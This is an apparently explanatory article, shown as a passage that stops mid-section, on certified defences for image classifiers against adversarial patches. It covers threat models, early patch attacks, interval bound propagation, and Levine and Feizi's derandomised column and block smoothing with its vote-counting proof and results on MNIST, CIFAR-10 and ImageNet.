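# Derandomised smoothing and region score maps for certifying vision models against adversarial patches

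## What is a patch attack, and what does it mean to certify a prediction against one?

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image in which an attacker can set every pixel to any value. The attacker chooses those values to make an image classifier, a neural network that assigns one label to a whole picture, give the wrong label. The patch can also be a printed sticker, placed on or near an object before a camera photographs the scene. A certified defence is a classifier that comes with a proof, for a given image, that no patch up to a stated size can change the label. Derandomised smoothing and region score maps are two ways to obtain such a proof. Both classify many small parts of the image separately and combine the results, so a patch can alter only a known number of those results.

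### The threat model

A threat model lists what the attacker may do. Certified defences generally adopt the one in *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020). The attacker can change pixels arbitrarily within one contiguous region, which can sit anywhere in the image, even on top of the object. The defender knows only an upper bound on the region's size. The attacker knows the whole defence, including its algorithm, architecture and weights, and succeeds by causing any wrong label.

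In symbols, let x be the original image, let p be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and let z be the attacker's chosen content. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Most work takes the region to be a square with a side of m pixels. This is less restrictive than it sounds. As Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, point out, an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels alone, so a proof for the square also covers every shape that fits inside it.

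On a 32×32 colour image, a 5×5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, few enough for a defender to check each one. At each position, the attacker sets 75 colour values with 256 levels each, which gives more than 10^180 possible patch contents, far too many to check.

Most research on adversarial images has studied a different attacker, one who changes every pixel slightly. Usually no pixel may change by more than some small amount ε, so that a person can't see the difference. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, call such changes global perturbations and patches local ones. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, object that global attacks implicitly require direct access to the network's input. An attacker with a sticker needs access only to the scene. Protection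 against global perturbations also does not imply protection against patches, because a guarantee that holds while every pixel stays within ε of its original value does not cover a patch that turns a black pixel white.

### How much damage a patch can do

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated a printable patch attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They pasted a patch onto random training images at random positions, scales and rotations, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to raise the average log-probability of a chosen target class. Because the average is taken over many images, the patch does not depend on any particular scene, and an attacker can print it without knowing where it will be placed. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker of the patch on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

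Brown and colleagues argue that a plainly visible sticker can still work as an attack, because many systems run with nobody checking each input and a person who notices the patch may take it for art. The patch transferred less well to unknown systems. It had some effect on a third-party phone application, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, showed that much smaller patches work if the attacker adds them to the digital image instead of printing them. Their patch measured 42×42 pixels in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area, and they kept it in the corners so that it would not cover the main object. At each step, their algorithm raised the network's score for the target class and lowered its score for whichever class currently scored highest. They attacked Inception v3, a strong classifier at the time, trained on ImageNet,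 the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Levine and Feizi summarise the outcome as a fall in ImageNet accuracy to 0%. Karmon and colleagues did change the predicted class every time when they placed reusable patches on 100 test images, but the pixel values in those patches could leave the range that an image can hold. When the values had to stay within that range, 78.9% of attempts caused a misclassification. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) reports that Inception v3 had 75.61% accuracy without an attack, 11.00% with a 42×42 LaVAN patch and 0.78% with a 60×60 one. Xiang and colleagues later attacked ResNet-50, another common network, with patches covering 3% of the pixels and got wrong answers on 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images. The 0% figure is therefore about right for patches slightly larger than 2% of the image, but it overstates the effect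 of 2% patches with valid pixel values in these early tests, although those still made most predictions wrong.

### Why defenders wanted proofs

The first defences tried to find the patch and neutralise it. Naseer and colleagues observed that adversarial patches contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their defence, local gradient smoothing, measures how sharply the image changes at each point, divides the image into overlapping 15×15 blocks, and selects the blocks where the average change exceeds a threshold. It then darkens the pixels in those blocks in proportion to the local change. With the strongest setting, accuracy was 71.05% on clean images and 70.90% under the 42×42 LaVAN attack.

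They also tried backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack designed for defences of this type. BPDA runs the image through the defence as normal, but computes which way to adjust the pixels as if the defence left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% when there was no defence.

Chiang and colleagues then attacked the same defence another way, by computing the gradient through the smoothing step itself. Some parts of the defence, such as the threshold, have no useful gradient, but the gradient through the smoothing step was enough to guide the attack. They also attacked digital watermarking, an earlier defence by Jamie Hayes that finds dense clusters of influential pixels and blanks them out. BPDA was enough for that attack. The table gives the remaining ImageNet accuracy, first under attacks that did not account for the defence and then under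 attacks that did.

| Defence | Patch | Attack ignores the defence | Attack accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42×42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 52×52 | 75% | 5% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60×60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42×42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 52×52 | 49% | 8% |
| Digital watermarking | 60×60 | 45% | 5% |

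These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, so the results under the full threat model would presumably have been even worse. The 18% that Naseer and colleagues had measured was a valid result for a weaker attack. Their attack aimed at one chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, and it used a cruder gradient. But a test of that sort can show only that one attack failed. Accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, and nobody knows how far below the bound the true value lies. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, still describe empirical defences as "routinely broken by adaptive attacks".

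### What a certificate promises

A defended model certifies a test image x with true label y if it returns y on x and provably returns y on every x′ that the threat model allows. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it certifies, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within the threat model, including attacks that have not yet been developed.

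An image without a certificate may still withstand the attack, because the method may be too weak to prove it. A low certified accuracy can therefore reflect a fragile classifier, a weak proof method or both.

Certified defences guarantee either recovery or detection. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines certified recovery to mean that if x has a certificate, the defence returns the same label for x and for every patched version of x. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, which allows a patch to change the label as long as the defence raises a warning when that happens. Xiang and colleagues chose recovery and call it the harder goal. The difference matters in use because a car that gets a warning instead of a speed limit still has to act, and an attacker who cannot force an error may settle for forcing warnings. Certified accuracy here always refers to recovery.

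### The first certified defence

Chiang and colleagues followed their attacks with the first defence against patches that came with a proof. They adapted interval bound propagation, which others had developed for small changes to every pixel. The method replaces each number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it.

Suppose first that the patch's position is known. Every pixel inside the patch gets the range from 0 to 1, since the attacker may choose anything, and every pixel outside gets a range of zero width at its actual value. The ranges then pass through the network one layer at a time. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b, and the input ranges have midpoints c and half-widths r, then

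- the output ranges have midpoints Wc + b
- the output ranges have half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

A unit might compute 2u − 3v, where u is a patch pixel between 0 and 1 and v is an outside pixel equal to 0.4. Its output then lies between −1.2 and 0.8. If the next step sets negative values to zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.8. At the end of the network, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no patch content at this position can change the prediction. The defender repeats the calculation for every patch position and certifies the image only if this condition holds at all of them.

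The proof is sound, but its bounds can be wider than necessary. If two units copy the same patch pixel and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two copies as independent. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer, so Chiang and colleagues trained the network on the bounds to learn weights that kept the final ranges narrow.

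On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, their best model for 5×5 patches had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy. Ordinary training gives the same architecture around 89% clean accuracy, so training for the certificate lowered it by over 40 points. It is hard to say how much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy came from loose bounds, but their smaller networks give a hint. Those networks had 24.9% certified accuracy, and their accuracy under a gradient attack on 400 images was 29.1%. Accuracy under the best possible attack would lie between these two figures, allowing for noise from the small sample.

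Computing time was the other difficulty. Training the largest network on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues trained it on 20 random positions at a time, which took 15.4 hours. The final certification still covered every position, so the shortcut did not weaken the proof. A 42×42 patch on a 299×299 image has 66,564 positions, about 85 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 case, and each one needs a pass through a much larger network. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) reached the same conclusion about large models and high-resolution images in *PatchCleanser*, a later paper on a masking defence.

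### Receptive fields, and counting in place of analysis

Interval bounds have to track the attacker's influence through the whole network. The alternative is to limit where that influence can reach. This approach relies on the receptive field, which is the part of the input image that can influence one output value of a network.

In a convolutional network each layer computes a value from a small window of the layer before. Take three layers with 3×3 windows that move one pixel at a time. A value in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels of the image. A value in the second depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer values, whose windows overlap and together span 5×5 pixels. A value in the third depends on 7×7, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, note for the same stack. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive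 Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. With window sizes k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …, the receptive field has the width

1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

If the first two layers of the example move two pixels at a time, the width grows from 7 to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.

Araujo and colleagues calculate that the receptive field grows to 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 1,311 in Inception v3, far wider than the 299-pixel images that LaVAN attacked. A patch in one corner can then reach most or all of the final values. It affects some of them more than others, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field count for much more than those at the edge, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Without a bound on how much the edge pixels matter, however, a proof has to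 assume that the patch may corrupt any value it can reach.

Suppose the earlier three-layer network, with its 7×7 receptive fields, produces one output for each pixel of a 32×32 image, 1,024 in all, and each output votes for one class. A 5×5 patch can affect only the outputs within three pixels of it, a block of at most 11 × 11 = 121. If 800 outputs vote "cat" on the clean image, "cat" keeps at least 679 votes even if the patch changes 121 of them. Any other class can have at most 345, the 224 votes that weren't for "cat" plus the 121 that changed. The prediction therefore stays "cat" whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

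This argument needs only a count of the outputs that the patch can reach, not bounds on the network's internal values. Derandomised smoothing gets the same kind of count from an ordinary network with a large receptive field by blanking out most of the image before each classification. Both methods make the proof easier but the classification harder, because the classifier has to recognise an object from a fragment of it.

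## How does voting over partly hidden images become a proof?

Levine and Feizi run an ordinary image classifier on many copies of an image, called ablations, each with all but one small part blanked out. The class that wins the most ablations becomes the answer for the whole image, and the proof comes from counting the ablations that could show any of the patch. They call the method structured ablation. Later papers call it derandomised smoothing because the network classifies every possible ablation rather than a random sample.

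### One vote per position

Column smoothing, the version that worked best, keeps one vertical band of the image visible at a time. For an image w pixels wide and bands b pixels wide, it works as follows.

1. Keep the b columns that start at column i, and replace every other pixel with a null value that stands for missing information.
2. Classify the result with the network, which is known as the base classifier, and record its answer as a vote.
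3. Repeat for every starting column from 1 to w. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left edge.
4. Add up the votes and return the class that has the most. If two classes tie, return the one that comes earlier in the fixed list of classes.

In symbols, let f_c(x, i) equal 1 if the band starting at column i votes for class c, and 0 if it does not. The count for class c is

n_c(x) = f_c(x, 1) + f_c(x, 2) + … + f_c(x, w),

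and the defended classifier g(x) returns the class with the largest count. Row smoothing does the same with horizontal bands. Block smoothing keeps a square of b×b pixels, with its corner at every pixel of the image in turn, so an image of height h has w × h ablations instead of w.

With wrap-around, some bands combine columns from opposite edges of the image. On an image 32 pixels wide with b = 4, the band that starts at column 31 consists of columns 31, 32, 1 and 2. But wrap-around also raises the number of votes from 29 to 32 without increasing the maximum number a patch can affect.

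Hidden pixels need a value that real pixels cannot have. Black doesn't work, because the network might not distinguish a hidden region from a dark one. Derandomised smoothing uses an encoding from an earlier defence against attackers who change scattered pixels, described in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019). The encoding doubles the number of colour channels, so colour images get six instead of three. In a grey image, a pixel of brightness v, between 0 and 1, becomes the pair (v, 1 − v). Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce.

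This precaution turned out to matter little. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replicated the results with hidden pixels set to 0. The guarantee also holds for any null value that doesn't depend on the pixels it replaces.

### How many votes a patch can touch

Suppose the patch covers columns j to j + m − 1. A band that starts at column i covers columns i to i + b − 1. The two overlap exactly when i is at least j − b + 1 and at most j + m − 1, which leaves m + b − 1 possible starting columns. The affected count for column smoothing is therefore

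Δ = m + b − 1.

With m = 5 and b = 4, a patch on columns 10 to 14 touches the eight bands that start at columns 7 to 14. Because the bands wrap around, this number is the same at the edges of the image. The formula does not include the patch's height, so making the patch wider increases the number of votes it can affect, but making it taller does not.

A block overlaps the patch only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. There are m + b − 1 ways to meet each condition, so for block smoothing

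Δ = (m + b − 1)².

These formulas also show why the visible pixels should be grouped together. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image, a visible 2×2 block overlaps the patch at 16 of its 64 positions, or 25%. Four visible pixels scattered at random would include at least one patch pixel about 46% of the time.

### The certificate

In the worst case, the patch switches every vote it touches from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch narrows the lead by two, so a patch that touches Δ votes can narrow it by at most 2Δ.

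Levine and Feizi's theorem adds a term for ties. Number the classes in their fixed order, and let 1[c > c′] equal 1 if c comes after c′ and 0 if it comes before. Suppose that for every other class c′

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2Δ + 1[c > c′].

Then g(x′) = c for every image x′ that differs from x only inside one m×m patch.

To prove it, compare the ablations of x and x′. If the visible part misses the patch, the two ablations are identical pixel for pixel, and the network gives the same vote on both. At most Δ ablations are left. Each of them contributes either 0 or 1 to the count of any class, so no count can rise or fall by more than Δ. For the winner c and any rival c′, this gives

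n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ ≥ n_c′(x) + Δ + 1[c > c′] ≥ n_c′(x′) + 1[c > c′].

If c comes after c′ in the list, c still has strictly more votes. If c comes before c′, it has at least as many, and a tie goes to c. So c′ cannot win in either case. The same holds for every rival, so the answer remains c.

The proof does not depend on the network's weights, architecture or training. With a poor network, few images pass the test, but the guarantee holds for each one that does. An image can pass even if its predicted label is wrong, but such images do not count towards certified accuracy.

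The argument is so short that some experts doubted it deserved publication. One NeurIPS reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper objected that both theorems, for columns and for blocks, were "simple counting arguments". According to the conference's final assessment, the idea was not technically deep, but a simple method with strong results was worth publishing, and the idea was likely to apply in other areas. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) used it to defend against attacks on training data, by training separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and taking their plurality vote.

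The test also works on an image that may already contain a patch. If the image passes, no change inside any single m×m square can alter its label. Removing the attacker's patch is such a change, so the label must be the same as on the clean image. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) shows that earlier masking defences cannot certify a successfully attacked image in this way. However, an attack can reduce the lead by up to 2Δ, and the remaining lead must still be at least 2Δ, so a clean image needs a large lead, about 4Δ, to guarantee that every patched version passes.

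### The numbers for CIFAR-10

For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the best column width was 4 pixels. A patch then touches 8 of the 32 votes, so the winner needs a lead of at least 16. If only two classes receive votes, the boundary is 24 votes to 8, because an attacker who switches eight votes produces a 16–16 tie. Ties go to the class listed first, and "cat" comes before "dog" in the usual CIFAR-10 list, so a 24–8 win passes the test for "cat" but not for "dog". Salman and colleagues avoid this asymmetry by always requiring a lead of more than 2Δ (here 16), which rejects a few images that the original rule accepts.

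The winning class can pass with fewer than three quarters of the votes, because the test compares it with each rival separately. If it gets 20 of 32 votes and the other 12 are split evenly among three classes, it leads each of them by 16, the same margin as 24 votes against a single rival's 8. Errors reduce the margin most when they all go to the same wrong class.

The same vote count can be tested against any patch size. A lead of 20 allows Δ = 10, which corresponds to a patch 7 pixels wide. With 4-pixel bands on a 32-pixel image, even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 32, so no certificate can cover a patch wider than 13 pixels.

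Blocks of 12×12 pixels give Δ = (5 + 12 − 1)² = 256 out of 1,024 votes, again a quarter. The required lead is 512 votes, half the total, as it was for columns (16 of 32). A block also shows nearly the same area as a column, 144 pixels compared with 128. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used 25-pixel bands on images 299 pixels wide against 42×42 patches, so a patch can affect 66 votes and the winner must lead by 132.

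The rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every vote the patch touches had gone to the winner. Suppose the CIFAR-10 count is 23 to 9, a lead of only 14. If every run of eight neighbouring bands contains at least two of the nine opposing votes, a patch can take at most six votes from the winner. The count becomes 17 to 15, and the label stays the same. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this more precise check, which examines each patch position separately and which several later defences use. The check requires more bookkeeping but no further runs of the network.

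### Letting the network abstain

So far each ablation has cast one vote for the network's top class. Levine and Feizi found a rule that works better on some datasets. The network gives each class a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and an ablation votes for every class whose score reaches a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, an ablation can vote for zero to three classes. The proof does not change, because each ablation still adds either 0 or 1 to each class's count.

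The benefit of abstaining is large on MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. A narrow band near the edge is often completely black. A network that must assign a digit to every band will assign an arbitrary one to a blank band, and probably the same one to many blank bands. For example, an image might have 18 informative bands that all vote correctly and 10 blank ones that all vote for the same wrong digit. The correct digit then leads by 8 votes, but bands 2 pixels wide need a lead of 12 against a 5×5 patch. If the blank bands abstain, the lead rises to 18 and the image is certified.

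On the 5,000 MNIST images used to choose settings, the highest certified accuracy without a threshold was 22.2%, at a band width of 6 pixels. With θ = 0.3, it reached 53.2%, at a width of 2 pixels. Part of the gain comes because the threshold makes narrower bands usable. These bands lower Δ but are blank more often. At a width of 2 pixels, certified accuracy without the threshold was only 19.2%, and clean accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 96.8% with the threshold.

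The results for very small blocks on MNIST fit this explanation. With blocks 1 to 3 pixels wide and no threshold, clean and certified accuracy were both 10.80%. A classifier that names the same digit for every image would produce that result, because it would be right about one time in ten and nothing could change its answer. With a threshold, clean accuracy for the same blocks was 9.76% and certified accuracy was 0%. Presumably every block abstained, all ten classes tied at zero votes, and the tie-breaking rule returned the first digit each time, with no lead over the other classes.

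Photographs rarely contain regions with no information, and the threshold barely matters on CIFAR-10. It raised the best certified accuracy for columns from 57.4% to 58.1% and lowered it for blocks from 56.1% to 55.7%.

Levine and Feizi expected that letting the network vote for several classes at once would help when there are many classes, because the correct class might regularly be among its top few without being first. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they tried four thresholds and got certified accuracies between 12.0% and 14.5%, with the best at θ = 0.2. They did not report a result without a threshold, so it is unclear whether the extra votes helped. The comparison used only 1,000 images, so differences of about a point may also be due to chance.

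### Training on fragments

A network trained on whole photographs would classify most ablations badly, because its training included no images that were almost entirely blank. Levine and Feizi therefore trained the base classifier on ablations. For each batch of training images, they picked one band or block position at random and hid everything outside it in every image. They used the same position for the whole batch to speed up training.

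The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all standard apart from the extra input channels. Training took about 1 GPU-hour on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4 and 15.4 hours on the same type of GPU for Chiang and colleagues' best interval-bound models.

Training does not use the patch size. Levine and Feizi also found that the best column width hardly depended on it, so one trained network can defend against a range of patch sizes.

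Salman and colleagues later found that ResNets overfit badly to the ablations, improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones. They reported that stopping training earlier raised the ImageNet ResNet-50's certified accuracy by nearly 10%, but their own comparison shows a smaller gain. For patches covering 2% of the image, their ResNet-50 with 19-pixel bands had a certified accuracy of 18.3%, against 14.0% for the original model. Their network also started from weights trained on whole ImageNet photographs, so early stopping may not explain all of the gain. Either way, the original ImageNet result understates what column smoothing can do with this network.

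### The results

Levine and Feizi chose the width and threshold on one set of images and measured the final accuracy on another, which had 5,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The table compares their results with those of Chiang and colleagues' interval bounds.

| Dataset and patch | Column width and threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Interval bounds: clean | Interval bounds: certified |
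|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | b = 2, θ = 0.3 | 96.5% | 52.4% | 92.0% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | b = 4, θ = 0.3 | 83.8% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | b = 25, θ = 0.2 | 44.6% | 13.9% | no result | no result |

On CIFAR-10, the vote raised clean accuracy by 36 points and certified accuracy by 27 points. The 26-point gap between clean and certified accuracy comes from images that the model classifies correctly but with too small a lead to certify.

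Interval bounds kept their advantage in certified accuracy on MNIST. A likely reason is that the images are small and simple enough for a modest network, whose bounds stay fairly narrow, while a 2-pixel-wide strip of a digit gives the base classifier very little information.

The ImageNet result is low in absolute terms, but Levine and Feizi point out that it roughly equals the 14% accuracy that local gradient smoothing kept under Chiang and colleagues' attack. Clean accuracy is lower, however, at 44.6% against about 71%.

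### Columns, rows, blocks and combinations

Columns gave higher certified accuracy than blocks on both datasets where Levine and Feizi compared them, by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on MNIST. Columns also take much less computation, because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns and 1,024 blocks. Classifying and certifying one image on a GPU took 0.006 seconds with columns and 0.17 seconds with blocks.

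The base classifier's accuracy on each type of ablation explains the CIFAR-10 result, since the best columns and the best blocks are almost equal in both the share of touched votes and the number of visible pixels. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found the classifier substantially more accurate on bands than on blocks, even when the bands contained slightly fewer pixels. A band crosses the whole picture from top to bottom and so takes in several parts of the scene, while a block shows only one neighbourhood.

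Salman and colleagues also found that columns worked better than blocks on ImageNet, using vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small tiles. They tried many block sizes and spacings, but blocks still certified up to 5% fewer images than columns. One of their best blocks measured 75×75 pixels on a 224×224 image. A 32×32 patch can affect 22% of the votes with either these blocks or their 19-pixel-wide columns, although a block shows about a third more pixels than a column.

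Levine and Feizi also tried ablations that show several separate blocks or columns at once. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they divided the image into a fixed grid of N cells, each cell being a block or a column, and showed every possible choice of k cells. If a patch can overlap at most a cells, then C(N − a, k) of the C(N, k) choices avoid it, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. The affected count is

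Δ = C(N, k) − C(N − a, k).

A 28×28 digit has 49 blocks of 4×4 pixels, and a 5×5 patch overlaps at most four of them. With two blocks visible there are 1,176 ablations, of which at least 990 avoid the patch, so Δ = 186. For each arrangement, the table gives the best certified accuracy on the 5,000 MNIST images used to choose settings, and the largest share of votes a patch can affect, calculated from the formulas.

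| Visible part | Votes a 5×5 patch can touch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, b = 2 | 6 of 28 (21%) | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| One row, b = 2 | 6 of 28 (21%) | 93.9% | 45.3% |
| One block, b = 8 | 144 of 784 (18%) | 96.0% | 44.0% |
| Two blocks, b = 4 | 186 of 1,176 (16%) | 92.3% | 43.4% |
| Three blocks, b = 4 | 4,234 of 18,424 (23%) | 95.0% | 41.4% |
| Four blocks, b = 4 | 62,881 of 211,876 (30%) | 96.3% | 38.3% |
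| Two columns, b = 1 | 125 of 378 (33%) | 96.5% | 39.2% |
| Two columns, b = 2 | 36 of 91 (40%) | 98.4% | 31.4% |
| Three columns, b = 1 | 1,505 of 3,276 (46%) | 97.7% | 9.4% |

Rows and columns have the same affected count, so the 8-point difference must come from the digits. Handwritten digits are apparently easier to identify from a vertical strip than from a horizontal one. This may not hold for other kinds of image, and Levine and Feizi tested rows on MNIST only.

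Showing more pieces generally raises clean accuracy, because the network sees more of the digit. But each added piece may also include part of the patch, so the share of votes the patch can touch rises quickly. With three columns, a patch can touch 46% of the votes, so the winner needs a lead of 92% of all votes, and few images reach it. Two small blocks come within a point of the best single block, but they need 1,176 classifications per image, compared with 28 for a single column.

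## What is gained and lost by dropping the randomness?

Column smoothing is based on randomised smoothing, a family of defences that run a base classifier on many randomly altered copies of an image and return its most common answer. Most of these defences have far too many possible copies to classify them all, so the defender classifies a random sample, estimates the result of the full vote, and certifies the image with a stated level of confidence. Levine and Feizi's patch defence instead classifies every possible copy and counts all the votes.

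In randomised smoothing, if an image x and its attacked version x′ are similar enough, the random changes can turn both into the same copies with similar probabilities. The base classifier receives only the copy, so its answer cannot depend on which image the copy came from. This guarantees that a class with a large enough share of the votes on x keeps its lead on x′.

### Why Gaussian noise does not suit patches

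The best-known version adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns class c on a noisy copy of x. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. By the standard bound, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, restate, the probability of c cannot fall below

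Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays at or above one half as long as r is at most σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p_c(x) = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

A 5×5 colour patch contains 75 colour values. If colours run from 0 to 1, the patch can change each value by up to 1 and move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to √75, or about 8.7. Over a mid-grey area, where no value can change by more than 0.5, it can still move the image by 4.3. A 42×42 patch can move an ImageNet image by almost 73.

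Certified radii are much smaller than the change a patch can make to an image. Zargarbashi and colleagues give 56.1% certified accuracy for Gaussian smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 moves the image by 1, which is outside that radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports ImageNet results at a radius of 1 with a different method. It builds the network so that its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

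Adding more noise increases the radius in principle, but the defender has to estimate p_c(x) from samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 95% lower confidence bound on p_c(x) is 0.05^(1/10,000), about 0.9997, and the radius is 3.43σ. A radius of 8.7 would require σ to be at least 2.5, so the typical noise would be two and a half times the range from black to white. With 100,000 copies, σ would still have to be about 2.2.

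It is also impossible for any classifier to meet a guarantee over this distance on every image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one of them by 0.15 moves the image by only 8.3. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog both have so little contrast that every value lies within 0.15 of mid-grey. A plain grey square is then within 8.7 of both. No classifier can give the square both labels, so at most one of the photographs can have a certificate for its correct label. A patch attacker could never turn either photograph into a grey square, but a guarantee based on Euclidean distance has to cover that change.

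### Keeping a few random pixels

A patch makes large changes to few pixels, so counting the changed pixels suits it better than measuring distance. Levine and Feizi had already developed a defence based on this count, called randomised ablation. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels, hides the rest and classifies the result. The attacker may change any ρ pixels by any amount. As with columns, an ablation that includes none of the changed pixels gets the same label before and after the attack.

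An image of h × w pixels has C(hw, k) possible ablations, of which C(hw − ρ, k) avoid all the changed pixels. The affected count Δ is the difference. Dividing it by the number of ablations gives the probability q that a random ablation includes at least one changed pixel:

q = Δ / C(hw, k) = 1 − C(hw − ρ, k) / C(hw, k).

When k and ρ are both small compared with the image, q is roughly kρ/hw. The attacker can lower the winning class's probability by at most q. If

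p_c(x) > 0.5 + q,

then p_c(x′) is still above 0.5, and no other class can overtake c.

An m×m patch is a special case with ρ = m², so the same certificate applies without a new proof. Levine and Feizi tried this on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 25, the number of pixels in a 5×5 patch. With 25 of the 1,024 pixels visible, clean accuracy was 68.3%, but certified accuracy was only 13.3%. The formula gives q of about 0.46 here, so the winning class needs more than 96% of the votes to be certified.

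With 50 visible pixels, clean accuracy rose to 74.7% but certified accuracy fell to zero, because q is about 0.72 and the winning class would need 122% of the votes. Certification is possible with at most 27 visible pixels, since q passes one half at 28. Above that limit, even a unanimous vote cannot be certified, however precisely the defender counts. With 150 visible pixels, clean accuracy was 85.7% and certified accuracy was still zero.

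The results on MNIST followed the same pattern at a lower level. Certified accuracy peaked at 7.6% with 5 visible pixels, where clean accuracy was 32.4%. With 25 visible pixels, clean accuracy rose to 93.2% but certified accuracy fell to zero.

The 13.3% figure for CIFAR-10 may understate what scattered pixels can achieve, because 25 was the smallest k that Levine and Feizi reported for that dataset. With 10 visible pixels, q would be about 0.22 and the winning class would need 72% of the votes. However, the network would make more mistakes with so few pixels, and the MNIST results don't suggest a dramatic improvement.

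### Separating the two gains

Column smoothing differs from randomised ablation in that the visible pixels are next to each other and the defender classifies every ablation. Levine and Feizi also tested an intermediate version that draws columns at random and estimates the vote, so the effect of each change can be measured separately. The table gives each version's highest certified accuracy against 5×5 patches and the setting that produced it.

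| Visible pixels | How the votes are counted | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Sampled | 13.3% (k = 25) | 7.6% (k = 5) |
| One column | Sampled | 50.4% (b = 6) | 16.3% (b = 6) |
| One column | Exact, one vote per ablation | 57.4% (b = 4) | 22.2% (b = 6) |
| One column | Exact, with threshold θ = 0.3 | 58.1% (b = 4) | 53.2% (b = 2) |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from the shape of the visible region. A patch overlaps 25% of the 4-pixel-wide columns. If a column's 128 pixels were scattered at random instead, at least one would fall inside the patch about 97% of the time. On MNIST, the risk of overlap is slightly higher for the best column setting (21%) than for the best scattered setting (15%), but the column setting leaves 56 pixels visible instead of 5.

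Exact counting added another 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on MNIST. Levine and Feizi attribute this gain to removing estimation error. That term covers two losses of very different sizes.

Sampling noise is one source of loss in the randomised method. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random columns to guess the winning class and another 10,000 to put a lower bound on its probability. With 10,000 samples and a true share of about 75%, the 95% lower bound is typically 0.7 percentage points below the estimate, while one column out of 32 is 3.1 points. At b = 4 the winner needs more than 75% of the votes, or at least 25 of the 32 columns. An image with exactly 25 would pass the sampled test almost every time, so noise can explain very little of the gap.

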